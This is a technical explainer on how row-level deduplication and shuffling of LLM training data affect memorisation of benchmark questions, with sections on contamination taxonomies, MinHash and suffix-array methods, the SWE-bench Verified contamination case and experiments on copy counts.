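# Row-level deduplication and shuffling as defences against memorising evaluation datasets

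## What does it mean for a model to memorise an evaluation set?

Row-level deduplication and shuffling are routine steps in preparing the text used to train large language models. A row is one record of that text, such as a web page, a file of program code, or a question with its answer. Deduplication keeps a single copy of each repeated row, and shuffling puts the rows into random order. Both steps affect how well a model memorises a particular piece of its training text. This matters when the text is an evaluation set (also called a test set or benchmark), a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure models. Many evaluation sets are public, and a model trained on their questions and answers may score well by recalling the answers. Its score then overstates how well it would do on questions it was not trained on.

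### How test questions get into training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. During training, a program runs the model over sequences of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those tokens slightly more probable. Each sequence fills the context window, the longest stretch of text the model can process at once. Most rows are shorter than that, so developers pack several into one sequence. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which documents are joined at random with a special token at each boundary and are sometimes split between two sequences.

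This training procedure handles test questions like any other text. If one of the rows is a page that quotes a test question, the weights shift towards the question's wording, just as they do for a recipe or a news story. If the page also gives the answer, the weights shift towards that too.

Web pages that contain evaluation questions are common. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for questions from 24 evaluation sets. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its overlapping 50-character pieces appeared in the collection. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, were dirty.

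They also traced some questions to their sources. A problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was on the website that publishes the competition's papers. A blog post had quoted a sample question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a research paper had quoted one from the science quiz OpenbookQA. A task from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, was on a site that records proposed code changes. One BigBenchHard question came from the revision history of a repository on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Most of the dirty questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from a newer dataset that reused the problems with deliberately faulty solutions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds discussion forums to these sources and warns that copies of a new benchmark spread so quickly that they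 are hard to exclude reliably.

It matters whether a leaked question appears with its answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) distinguish the leak of an input alone from the leak of an input with its label, meaning the correct answer. Of the dirty questions that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. In a web crawl from January 2025, the figure was 58%, and another 30.2% appeared with no answer. A language model classified the questions, so these shares are approximate. The search found only exact matches and would have missed a question with small changes throughout its wording.

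### Three senses of "identically"

Saying that a model has seen an evaluation set "identically" can mean three different things. Suppose an evaluation set has 500 rows and is published as one file. A forum user posts row 17 with its answer, and 40 other sites copy the post.

In the simplest sense, the model trains on row 17 in its published wording, which requires only one page. In the second sense, it trains on that row repeatedly, because all 41 pages containing it are in the training data. In the third sense, it trains on the whole set in canonical order, which is the order of the published file. It can then learn which question follows which, as well as the questions themselves.

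Deduplication reduces repetition, and can cut the 41 pages to one if they are alike enough for the comparison to match them. Shuffling breaks up the order by scattering the 500 rows among all the others. It moves whole rows, so if the entire file entered the collection as a single row, the order inside that row survives. After both steps, the training data still contains an identical copy of each row. The model sees row 17, for example, word for word once in every epoch (a full pass over the data).

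The canonical order also matters to outsiders looking for leaks. Some detection methods ask a model to recite part of a dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this detects contamination of the dataset as a file but misses questions that arrived one at a time. Another method, reviewed in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025), assumes that a model with no exposure to a test set should assign about equal probability to every order of its rows. Shuffled training data can therefore contain every question in a test set and still leave little for either method to detect.

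### Deduplication and decontamination

Deduplication removes repeated text within the training data, while decontamination removes training data that matches an evaluation set. They are easy to confuse because they use similar text-matching techniques. But if a test question is in the training data, deduplication leaves at least one copy of it, whereas decontamination removes every copy it finds.

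Deduplication cut the web collection for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It kept the most recent document from each cluster of near-identical ones. If a cluster consists of pages that quote a test question, one of those pages stays. If the web holds 12 copies of each row in the 500-row set above, perfect deduplication removes 5,500 of the 6,000 copies but leaves the whole test in the training data. Deduplication also keeps a question that occurs only once, since it has no duplicate to match.

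The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deduplication and filtering against evaluation sets as separate operations. When two documents match, deduplication drops the one ranked lower by source and quality. The filter then compares each training document with designated evaluation sets and discards it if the overlap is large, however many copies there are.

The copy that deduplication leaves can still be harmful. Wei and colleagues inserted test questions into their models' training data, and accuracy on three of the evaluation sets rose for questions inserted just once.

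### Kinds of contamination

Contamination is the presence of evaluation material, in any form, in training data. Fu and colleagues give this a formal shape. Let D_M be the training data of a model M, and let b(x, x′) equal 1 if two rows x and x′ count as the same and 0 if they do not. Then

f(M, x) = 1 if D_M contains some row x′ with b(x, x′) = 1, and f(M, x) = 0 otherwise.

A test row x is contaminated when f(M, x) = 1. An evaluation set is fully contaminated when every row is contaminated, and partially contaminated when at least one row is.

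Whether a test question counts as contaminated depends on b, which the researcher has to choose. A paraphrased question counts as clean if b requires identical text, but as contaminated if b is looser. The definition depends only on whether a matching row exists, not on how many there are or where they appear in the data. Removing exact duplicates and shuffling the rest therefore leave f unchanged for every test row, so a developer who has done both cannot claim on that basis that the data is free of test questions.

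Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, sort contamination by what has happened to the test set on its way into the training data. Some of their categories describe the dataset as a whole:

- Verbatim: the full set is present in its published form.
- Selection: only some of the rows are present.
- Distribution: the rows are present but lie scattered among other data, so that they no longer follow one another.

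Others describe the individual row (the "instance"):

- Masking: part of the row is missing, for example the answer.
- Noising: the row has altered content, for example a paraphrased question.
- Augmenting: the row has additional text around it.

In these terms, shuffling turns verbatim contamination into distribution contamination. Palavalli and her co-authors also trained models on several of these variants to compare their effects on scores.

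### From contamination to an inflated score

Memorisation means that a model retains particular training text, which shows when it reproduces the text or gives it unusually high probability. Score inflation is the part of a model's score that comes from having trained on the test. Contamination does not always lead to memorisation, and a model can memorise test text without its score being inflated.

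If one page among billions in the training data contains the test question "A box holds 12 pens. How many pens are in 7 boxes?", with the answer 84, the test is contaminated. The trained model shows no sign of memorisation if, given the first sentence, it continues with something else and assigns the original wording no higher probability than that of a similar question it was not trained on. If it recites the question and the answer, it has memorised the row. This inflates its score only if recall supplies an answer it would otherwise have got wrong, so a model that can multiply 12 by 7 anyway gets the same score as it would have without the leak.

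Experiments confirm both gaps. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into training data and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on held-out questions. They measured training length against the Chinchilla guideline of about 20 training tokens per model weight. A model with 124 million weights, trained on 15 times the guideline amount, did no better on questions inserted 12 times than on held-out ones, within the margin of error. A model with 774 million weights, trained on the guideline amount, scored 64.8% on questions inserted four times and 49.2% on held-out ones. How much a leak raises accuracy therefore depends on the size of the model and the amount of other text in its training data.

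*Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) is the standard reference on the gap between memorisation and inflation. Magar and Schwartz trained BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on Wikipedia mixed with 100 copies of labelled test rows. They measured memorisation as the model's advantage in filling in the labels of rows it had seen over those it had not. What they call exploitation is the same advantage on the actual task, after further training for that task. In one setting with movie-review data, memorisation was 15% and exploitation was below 1%. BERT is small and old, and Magar and Schwartz doubt that every result carries over to larger models.

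In newer models, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, fell as they inserted more copies of its questions. They had inserted the questions in a multiple-choice format but tested the models in a fill-in-the-blank format.

The amount of memorisation a researcher finds also depends on how they measure it. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages four times, their larger model gave the passages measurably higher probability, but a test of word-for-word reproduction showed a difference only from 16 copies. Magar and Schwartz saw more exploitation than memorisation when the test rows came early in training, and concluded that their measure of memorisation was only a lower bound. A model's failure to recite a test is therefore weak evidence that contamination did not affect its score.

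### The case of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard measure of programming ability, and urged other developers to do the same. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each built from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The original human fix is called the gold patch.

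OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty tasks: reviewers found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently. The second is contamination, which OpenAI first noticed when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes, and the recall plainly helped the score here.

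OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 held the gold patch and could vary its prompts. One automated judge graded how much the target model revealed, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three targets reproduced details of some tasks:

| Model | What it received | What it reproduced |
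|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's identifier and part of its description | The file, the function and the exact new condition in the fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and the topic of the task | The file, the function, a code comment and the four lines of code that the fix changed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier alone | Details of the description and the code change, with line numbers |

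The Gemini example is the strongest evidence, because the prompt gave the model so little to build on. The Claude example is weaker evidence that the model memorised the benchmark. The fix deletes the lines that the model recited, so those lines were also in the project's ordinary source code, and the model could have learned them there. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often the models recalled benchmark content.

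In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a different group of models. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece, without giving the model access to the code, and noted what it added from memory. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled the patch or the tests. The 65% figure includes cases where the model named only the affected file, which someone who knows the project might sometimes guess.

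Chen and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to measuring inflation. They disguised the projects by reordering and rewriting code and changing names, without altering what the programs do. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower success rates on tasks newer than the models, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

A single bug fix may reach the training data as source code, a release note, a proposed change and a discussion of the bug. Row-level deduplication would keep all four because their texts differ.

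OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probing had found rarer and milder leaks there. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. Anthropic has kept using the SWE-bench family but filters the tasks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three of these benchmarks for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged tasks from the headline scores.

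## How does row-level deduplication find and remove copies?

Deduplication programs reduce each row to a few numbers that a computer can sort or look up, and look more closely only where those numbers match. This avoids comparing every row with every other, which is impossible for a web collection. The 38.7 billion documents that entered deduplication for *Olmo 3*, for example, form about 750 billion billion pairs. Hashing finds identical rows, MinHash finds rows that share most of their wording, and suffix arrays find long passages that occur in more than one place.

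### Exact duplicates

The program may first normalise each row so that differences in capitalisation or repeated spaces don't count. It then computes a hash of each row, a fixed-length number that depends on the whole text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and with the 128-bit hashes that Olmo 3 uses, different texts almost never do. The program groups the rows by hash and keeps one from each group.

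The web text for Olmo 3 came from 104 crawls, snapshots of the web that Common Crawl publishes several times a year. Hashing within each crawl removed 24% of the documents, and a second pass over all the crawls together removed another 43%. So most of the exact copies were in different crawls. One reason is that successive crawls often revisit pages that have not changed, as *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) points out.

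A Bloom filter does the same job with less memory. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. The program uses each document's hashes to choose several positions in the row. If the bits there are all 1 already, the program drops the document as a copy; otherwise it sets them to 1 and keeps the document. A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy, but it sometimes drops a unique document because earlier documents set the same bits to 1. For the open model *K2-V2* (2025), the developers set this error rate at one in a thousand and removed about 17% of their documents.

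Exact matching misses copies that differ even slightly. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) shows a pair of sentences that differ in little more than a comma. Stripping punctuation would make them match, but it would not help with another pair in the paper, two printings of a news report, where one opens with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)".

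Stronger normalisation catches more copies but also merges rows that should stay separate. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tried treating every number as 0 when matching groups of lines. Under such a rule, "A box holds 12 pens. How many pens are in 7 boxes?" would match the same question with 30 pens per box and 4 boxes, even though the answers differ.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

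To find near-duplicates, a program needs a measure of similarity. It cuts each row into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words, often five words long. If A and B are the sets of shingles in two rows, their Jaccard similarity is

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of shingles that occur in both rows divided by the number that occur in at least one. It is 1 when the sets are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common.

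Computing s for every pair would take far too long. MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997, avoids this as follows:

1. A hash function turns every shingle into a number, and the program stores the smallest number for each row. Among all the shingles in two rows, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The rows store the same number only if that shingle occurs in both, so the chance of agreement is s.
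2. The program repeats this with many hash functions. The resulting list of numbers is the row's signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of s. With 64 hash functions and a true s of 0.5, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.06.
3. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two rows that agree on every number in at least one band become a candidate pair. This step is called locality-sensitive hashing, and it means that the program never has to look at pairs with no band in common.
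4. In many pipelines, the program then compares the candidates more carefully and rejects pairs below a threshold.
5. It joins the remaining pairs into clusters and keeps one row from each.

The chance that two rows become a candidate pair follows from the third step. They agree on all r numbers of a given band with probability s^r, and fail to do so with probability 1 − s^r. They fail in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of at least one matching band is therefore

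P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 hashes for FineWeb, a large open collection of English web text. A pair with s = 0.75 matches in any given band with probability s^8, or about 0.10. It misses all 14 bands with probability 0.90^14, or about 23%, so the program flags it 77% of the time. The table shows the results for this and three other published settings.

| Setting | Bands × hashes | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 |
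|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 16 × 4 | 64% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Penedo and colleagues (FineWeb) | 14 × 8 | 5% | 77% | 92% |
| *Olmo 3* | 26 × 11 | 1% | 67% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues | 450 × 20 | 0.04% | 76% | 99.5% |

Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hashes per row, which gave a sharp cut-off between pairs that count as similar and those that do not. Penedo and colleagues accepted a more gradual cut-off to save computing time and storage. The Somali pipeline flags many pairs that are only half alike, but then computes each flagged pair's exact similarity and keeps as matches only those at 0.8 or above.

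FineWeb has no such check, so one matching band is enough for it to treat two documents as duplicates. Its clusters are also transitive. If documents A and B both match C, all three join one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. The program then keeps one of the three at random. The Olmo 3 developers guarded against false matches by computing the similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents. For larger clusters, they ran MinHash again with a much stricter setting.

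Which copy is kept can matter when a test question has leaked. Two near-identical pages may both quote the question while only one gives the answer. A random choice may keep either page, the Olmo 3 rule keeps the newer one, and the K2-V2 rule ranks documents from curated sources above crawled pages. None of these rules depends on whether a page includes the answer.

### Why short test questions slip through

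The question about pens has 12 words and therefore eight five-word shingles. Suppose another row contains the same question with "items" in place of the second "pens". That word is in five of the eight shingles, so only three survive unchanged:

- a box holds 12 pens
- box holds 12 pens how
- holds 12 pens how many

The two versions share three shingles, and each has five that the other lacks. That makes 13 distinct shingles, so s is 3/13, or about 0.23. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that the program flags the pair is about one in 9,000.

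The same change lowers s less in a longer text. Replacing one word in the middle of an n-word row gives s = (n − 9)/(n + 1), so the row needs 39 words for s to reach 0.75 and 49 words for 0.8. MinHash is therefore much better at catching a lightly edited article than a quiz question with similar edits.

A second check on the candidate pairs would rarely help with the short question, because MinHash selects the candidates and would almost never select this pair. Lee and colleagues check candidates by edit similarity. They divide the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtract the result from 1. One substitution in 12 words gives about 0.92, well above their threshold of 0.8, so the pair would count as duplicates if it reached this check. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses MinHash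 to select pairs before filtering them by edit distance.

Shorter shingles help a little. With the three-word shingles of the Somali pipeline, the two versions share 7 of 13 shingles, so s is 0.54. The program would flag the pair about three times in four, then reject it because s is below 0.8. Copies that differ by more than a word or two are even harder to detect. A later section covers paraphrases and translations.

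### Repeated passages and suffix arrays

Two rows can share a long passage and still be quite different overall. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues joined a whole dataset into one long sequence and built a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order.

Their example is the word "banana". Its suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", which start at positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. The string "ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two suffixes that begin with it are next to each other in the list. Suffixes that begin with the same repeated string are always grouped together in this way, so a program can find every repetition by going through the list once and comparing neighbours.

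Lee and colleagues counted a passage as a duplicate if at least 50 tokens matched exactly. They had inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length to be safe. Building the suffix array for C4, a 350-gigabyte web collection, took under 12 hours on one large machine.

The threshold makes the method unsuitable for short rows. One of the corpora that Lee and colleagues examined consists of single sentences, and 90% of its rows have fewer than 50 tokens. The program cannot match these rows even to identical copies. *CCI4.0* (2025) describes a Chinese and English training collection whose developers deliberately exempted short text, setting a length threshold of 800 and a minimum of 35 words to avoid removing too much of it. A 12-word question is too short for either method to remove its copies.

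Some implementations keep one copy of a repeated passage, while others delete every copy. Lee and colleagues describe cutting the passage from one of two matching rows. *GneissWeb* (2025), which uses a collection derived from FineWeb, and *Olmo 3* both keep one copy and contrast this with earlier practice, which removed them all. Deleting every copy removes a long test question that appears twice but leaves one that appears only once.

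The Olmo 3 developers also added a rule for fragments, based on repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 to 100 English words. If a stretch of text begins and ends with such strings, and they cover at least 80% of it, the program deletes the whole stretch. A test question that occurs only once could therefore be deleted if it stood between two long pieces of repeated boilerplate.

### How much duplication Lee and colleagues found

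Lee and colleagues applied MinHash and suffix arrays to four corpora: C4, the news corpus RealNews, the single-sentence corpus LM1B, and English Wikipedia. Each has a validation set, a portion held back from training to evaluate the model.

| Corpus | Training rows with a near-duplicate in the training data | Validation rows with a near-duplicate in the training data | Training tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
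|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 4.60% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 14.35% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 4.92% | 0.76% |
| Wikipedia | 0.39% | 0.72% | 2.76% |

C4 and RealNews had already been deduplicated by simpler methods. RealNews was deduplicated with a Bloom filter that compared only the first 100 characters of each article. This method misses copies of a story that open with different words, a common form of duplication in news.

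Most clusters in C4 were small, and 1.8 million of them were pairs, but one had 250,933 members. A single 61-word advertising passage occurred 61,036 times in the training data and 61 times in the validation set. Much of the duplicated text was machine-generated, with only a place name, product or date changed from one page to the next.

The overlap with validation sets shows how easily test text ends up in training data when both come from the same source. It does not measure benchmark leakage, since benchmarks mostly come from other sources. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of benchmarks by Dodge and colleagues, who found that up to 14.4% of the test examples for various standard tasks appeared word for word in C4, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

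When a text occurred in both the training and validation sets of a corpus, Lee and colleagues deleted the training copy and kept the validation copy. Their deduplication therefore also decontaminated the training set, but only because they included the validation set in the comparison.

### When the rows are different units

Deduplication compares rows, and the same test can enter a collection in rows of very different sizes. Suppose a test has 500 questions of 12 words each. One person uploads the published file, which becomes one row of 6,000 words. Another uploads a version with one question per row. Other people discuss individual questions on forums.

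The file has 5,996 five-word shingles if all of them are distinct. A row with a single question has eight, all of which are also in the file. Their similarity is 8/5,996, or about 0.001, even though the file contains the whole row. When one row contains another, s can be no higher than the ratio of their shingle counts. For s to reach 0.75, the smaller row needs at least three-quarters as many shingles as the larger one.

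Forum pages do not match each other either. Two 500-word pages that share only the 12-word question have eight shingles in common out of 984, so s is about 0.008. If 41 separate discussions contain the same question, document-level deduplication keeps all 41 pages. A collection with no duplicate rows can therefore still contain the same question dozens of times.

Suffix arrays can match text across units because they compare passages at any position in any row. They would catch a long problem statement that occurs both in the test file and on a forum, or a web page that reproduces several short questions in canonical order, since together these exceed 50 tokens. But the match breaks off wherever the formatting differs. Many test files separate the texts with field names, such as "question" and "answer", that web pages usually omit.

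### Removing documents, paragraphs or lines

Removing smaller units of text avoids part of this problem. Penedo and colleagues report that among earlier web collections, CC-100 removed repeated paragraphs, OSCAR removed repeated lines, and C4 compared windows of three lines. If a test question is on its own line, line-level removal can match it across 41 otherwise different forum pages and delete 40 copies. But it may leave the answer and discussion on those pages if they are worded differently each time.

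Removing repeated lines also removes lines from ordinary text. Penedo and colleagues tried several finer methods on FineWeb after document-level deduplication. Keeping one occurrence of each line removed 77.8% of the remaining tokens, and keeping one occurrence of each three-line group removed 80.9%. Models trained on the results scored worse than models trained on data deduplicated only at the document level.

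*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a more favourable result for removing duplicates below the document level. On FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, document-level MinHash lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 51.89 to 51.51. Keeping one copy of each repeated segment raised it to 52.14, and a method that accounts for a segment's frequency and length reached about 52.9. These differences are small, so it remains unclear which level of deduplication is better for model quality.

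As a side effect, line-level removal can delete the markers used to identify evaluation files. Some benchmark makers put the same unusual string, often called a canary string, in every test file so that developers can search for it and exclude the files. A program that keeps one occurrence of each line deletes this string from all but one file and leaves the questions, which differ from file to file. A search for the string then finds only that one file.

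Whether this happens depends on the rule. One variant that Penedo and colleagues tried removes only lines of at least ten words, so it would keep a shorter marker. Their three-line variant deletes a marker only if the neighbouring lines also repeat. A suffix-array program deletes a marker if it and the repeated text around it together reach the threshold, which might happen when every file opens with the same licence notice. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often recur across documents, so a program may similarly remove an attribution and leave the text it belongs to. Document-level removal does not separate a marker from its file. A developer who relies on markers should therefore search for them before removing lines or passages.

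### How large open collections deduplicate now

Nearly all recent open collections use MinHash, but they differ in how widely they apply it. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* covers crawls up to June 2025 and contains 18.5 trillion tokens, according to its official page. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's web collection, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) extends that collection with three crawls from 2025, prepared the same way. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 1,000 languages other than English.

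| Collection | Where it looks for near-duplicates | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (Hugging Face) | Within each crawl | None across crawls |
| *Olmo 3* | Within each of 32 parts of the collection | Exact copies across all crawls; repeated passages within parts |
| Nemotron-CC (Su and colleagues) | Across all crawls | Repeated passages within eighths of crawls |
| *K2-V2* | Across 99 crawls and the curated sources | Bloom filter for exact copies |
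| FineWeb2 (Penedo and colleagues) | Across all crawls, one language at a time | Records how many copies each document had |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Within and across all sources | Exact copies; edit-distance check |

Penedo and colleagues at first deduplicated all of FineWeb's crawls together, starting with the newest and removing from each older crawl whatever matched a newer one. This left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them scored little better than models trained on data with all its duplicates. The process had removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. To compare what was kept with what was removed, they trained one model on the surviving text from a 2013 crawl and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated by itself. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of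 keywords, presumably because good pages stay online and recur in later crawls, while junk is more often unique.

They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. They argue that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

The weak point in this argument, as it applies to memorisation, is that the test runs were short. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the collection. A page that occurs once in each of 100 crawls would appear fewer than two times, on average, in such a sample. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and show by simulation that a sample of 1 billion tokens would contain almost no repeats even if every document had 100 copies. A developer who trains on the whole collection uses every copy, and FineWeb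 can contain about 110 copies of a page with a test question if the page has stayed online unchanged since 2013.

Other groups have measured how many duplicates remain after partial deduplication. Su and colleagues report that roughly 80% of both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are near-duplicates, and give this as a reason for deduplicating globally before very long training runs. *Primus* (2025), which introduces a cybersecurity dataset, reports that removing duplicates reduced 1.21 billion tokens from FineWeb to 0.23 billion. In its test, a model trained on the deduplicated text performed better than one trained on an equally large sample with duplicates.

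Splitting a collection into parts before deduplicating it has a similar effect. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that one copy of the RefinedWeb collection had been deduplicated in 16 parts, and that a single MinHash pass over the whole copy would have removed another 45% of its documents. The Olmo 3 developers used 32 parts. If documents are assigned to parts at random, a cluster of 41 similar but not identical pages will spread over about 23 of them, and one page will survive in each. Splitting does not affect exact copies, because the hashing step that removes them covers the whole collection.

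Developers accept this partly to save computation. *FOLD* (2026) notes that each new document in a growing dataset must be checked against everything collected so far, which takes steadily more computation. Deduplicating each new crawl separately avoids that.

Another reason to keep duplicates, or at least a record of them, is that the number of copies indicates quality. In FineWeb2, documents with no copies and documents with extremely many both failed the quality filters more often than those in between. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed the duplicates but recorded the size of each cluster, which they used to decide how often to repeat the surviving document, up to ten times. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, stores similar weights and caps them for very large clusters, which are often spam. The teams behind Olmo 3 and K2-V2 also deduplicated thoroughly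 so that they could choose which documents to repeat. If a page containing a test question had a moderate number of copies and passes the filters, such a scheme may put several copies of it back into the training data.

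## How much less does a model remember when copies are removed?

Models reproduce much less of their training text after deduplication. In the first experiments, the reduction ranged from threefold to fourteenfold, depending on the method and the measure. The effect on test scores is harder to predict from the number of copies, because it also depends on model size, the amount of other training text, and the kind of answer the test requires.

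### Models trained on deduplicated text

Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of the web corpus C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated 50-token passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers counted a generated token as memorised if it was part of a 50-token run that also occurred word for word in the training data. The table gives the share of memorised tokens.

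| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced the share by a factor of 10 or 14 after one epoch, but by a factor of only 6 or 9 after two, partly because the deduplicated models copied more after a second pass over the same rows.

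Lee and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens of documents and compared the continuations with the real text. When a document had duplicates in the original C4, the model trained on that corpus closely matched the real text more than 40% of the time. Models trained on deduplicated data still copied such documents more often than documents without duplicates, which suggests that deduplication missed some copies.

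The same study contains early evidence on inflated evaluation results. It used perplexity to measure how well the models predicted held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The smaller models all had similar perplexity on validation documents with no duplicates. But on validation documents that also occurred in the original C4 training data, the model trained on that data did clearly better than the models trained on deduplicated data.

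This comparison shows the effect of removing every copy, however, because Lee and colleagues had also deleted the training documents that matched validation documents.

A published model, Transformer-XL, showed a similar pattern. Its perplexity was 10.11 on validation sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.58 on the rest. This is weaker evidence because the two figures come from different sentences. Repeated text is often formulaic, so a model may predict it well without having memorised it.

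In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the same three 1.5-billion-parameter models with prompts from C4. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model, given the opening, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained on that corpus completed 3.6%, while the model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2%.

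Deduplication stopped helping for passages with more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect this is because no method fast enough for a web corpus finds every copy. If a program removes 95% of a text's copies, 20 copies are reduced to one, but 1,000 are reduced to 50, which is more than enough for a model to learn the text well.

They also examined OPT, a family of models trained on deduplicated data that overlaps with the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes. An OPT model with 66 billion weights could reproduce less of the Pile than a model with 125 million weights trained on the Pile itself. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to deduplication, because OPT's developers also left out parts of the Pile and added other sources.

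### How recall grows with the number of copies

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of copy count more closely in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile. They sorted passages by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and took 1,000 from each range. The share that a model could complete rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies. A model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies when given 150 tokens of context.

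Some passages are so predictable that a model could complete them without having trained on them. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages and a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memory.

The number of copies matters even more when a model generates text without a prompt. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Removing nine of the ten copies would therefore reduce how often a model generates the sequence by far more than tenfold.

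A model can also remember more than a given prompt reveals. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages that Carlini and colleagues tested when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. Many test questions are shorter than 50 tokens, so prompting with the question alone may miss text the model has memorised.

### Test questions planted in known numbers

How much of a test a model can recite does not directly determine its score, so researchers have planted test questions in training data and measured the effect on accuracy. In the BERT experiments described earlier, Magar and Schwartz found that both extra copies and a larger model increased exploitation. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on text containing either the test inputs alone or the inputs with their answers.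 Scores rose significantly when the answers were included.

Bordt and colleagues planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion weights. To save computation, they divided the questions into groups and included a different number of copies of each group in the same training run. Their results, quoted earlier, show that the number of copies alone is a poor predictor of the effect on accuracy.

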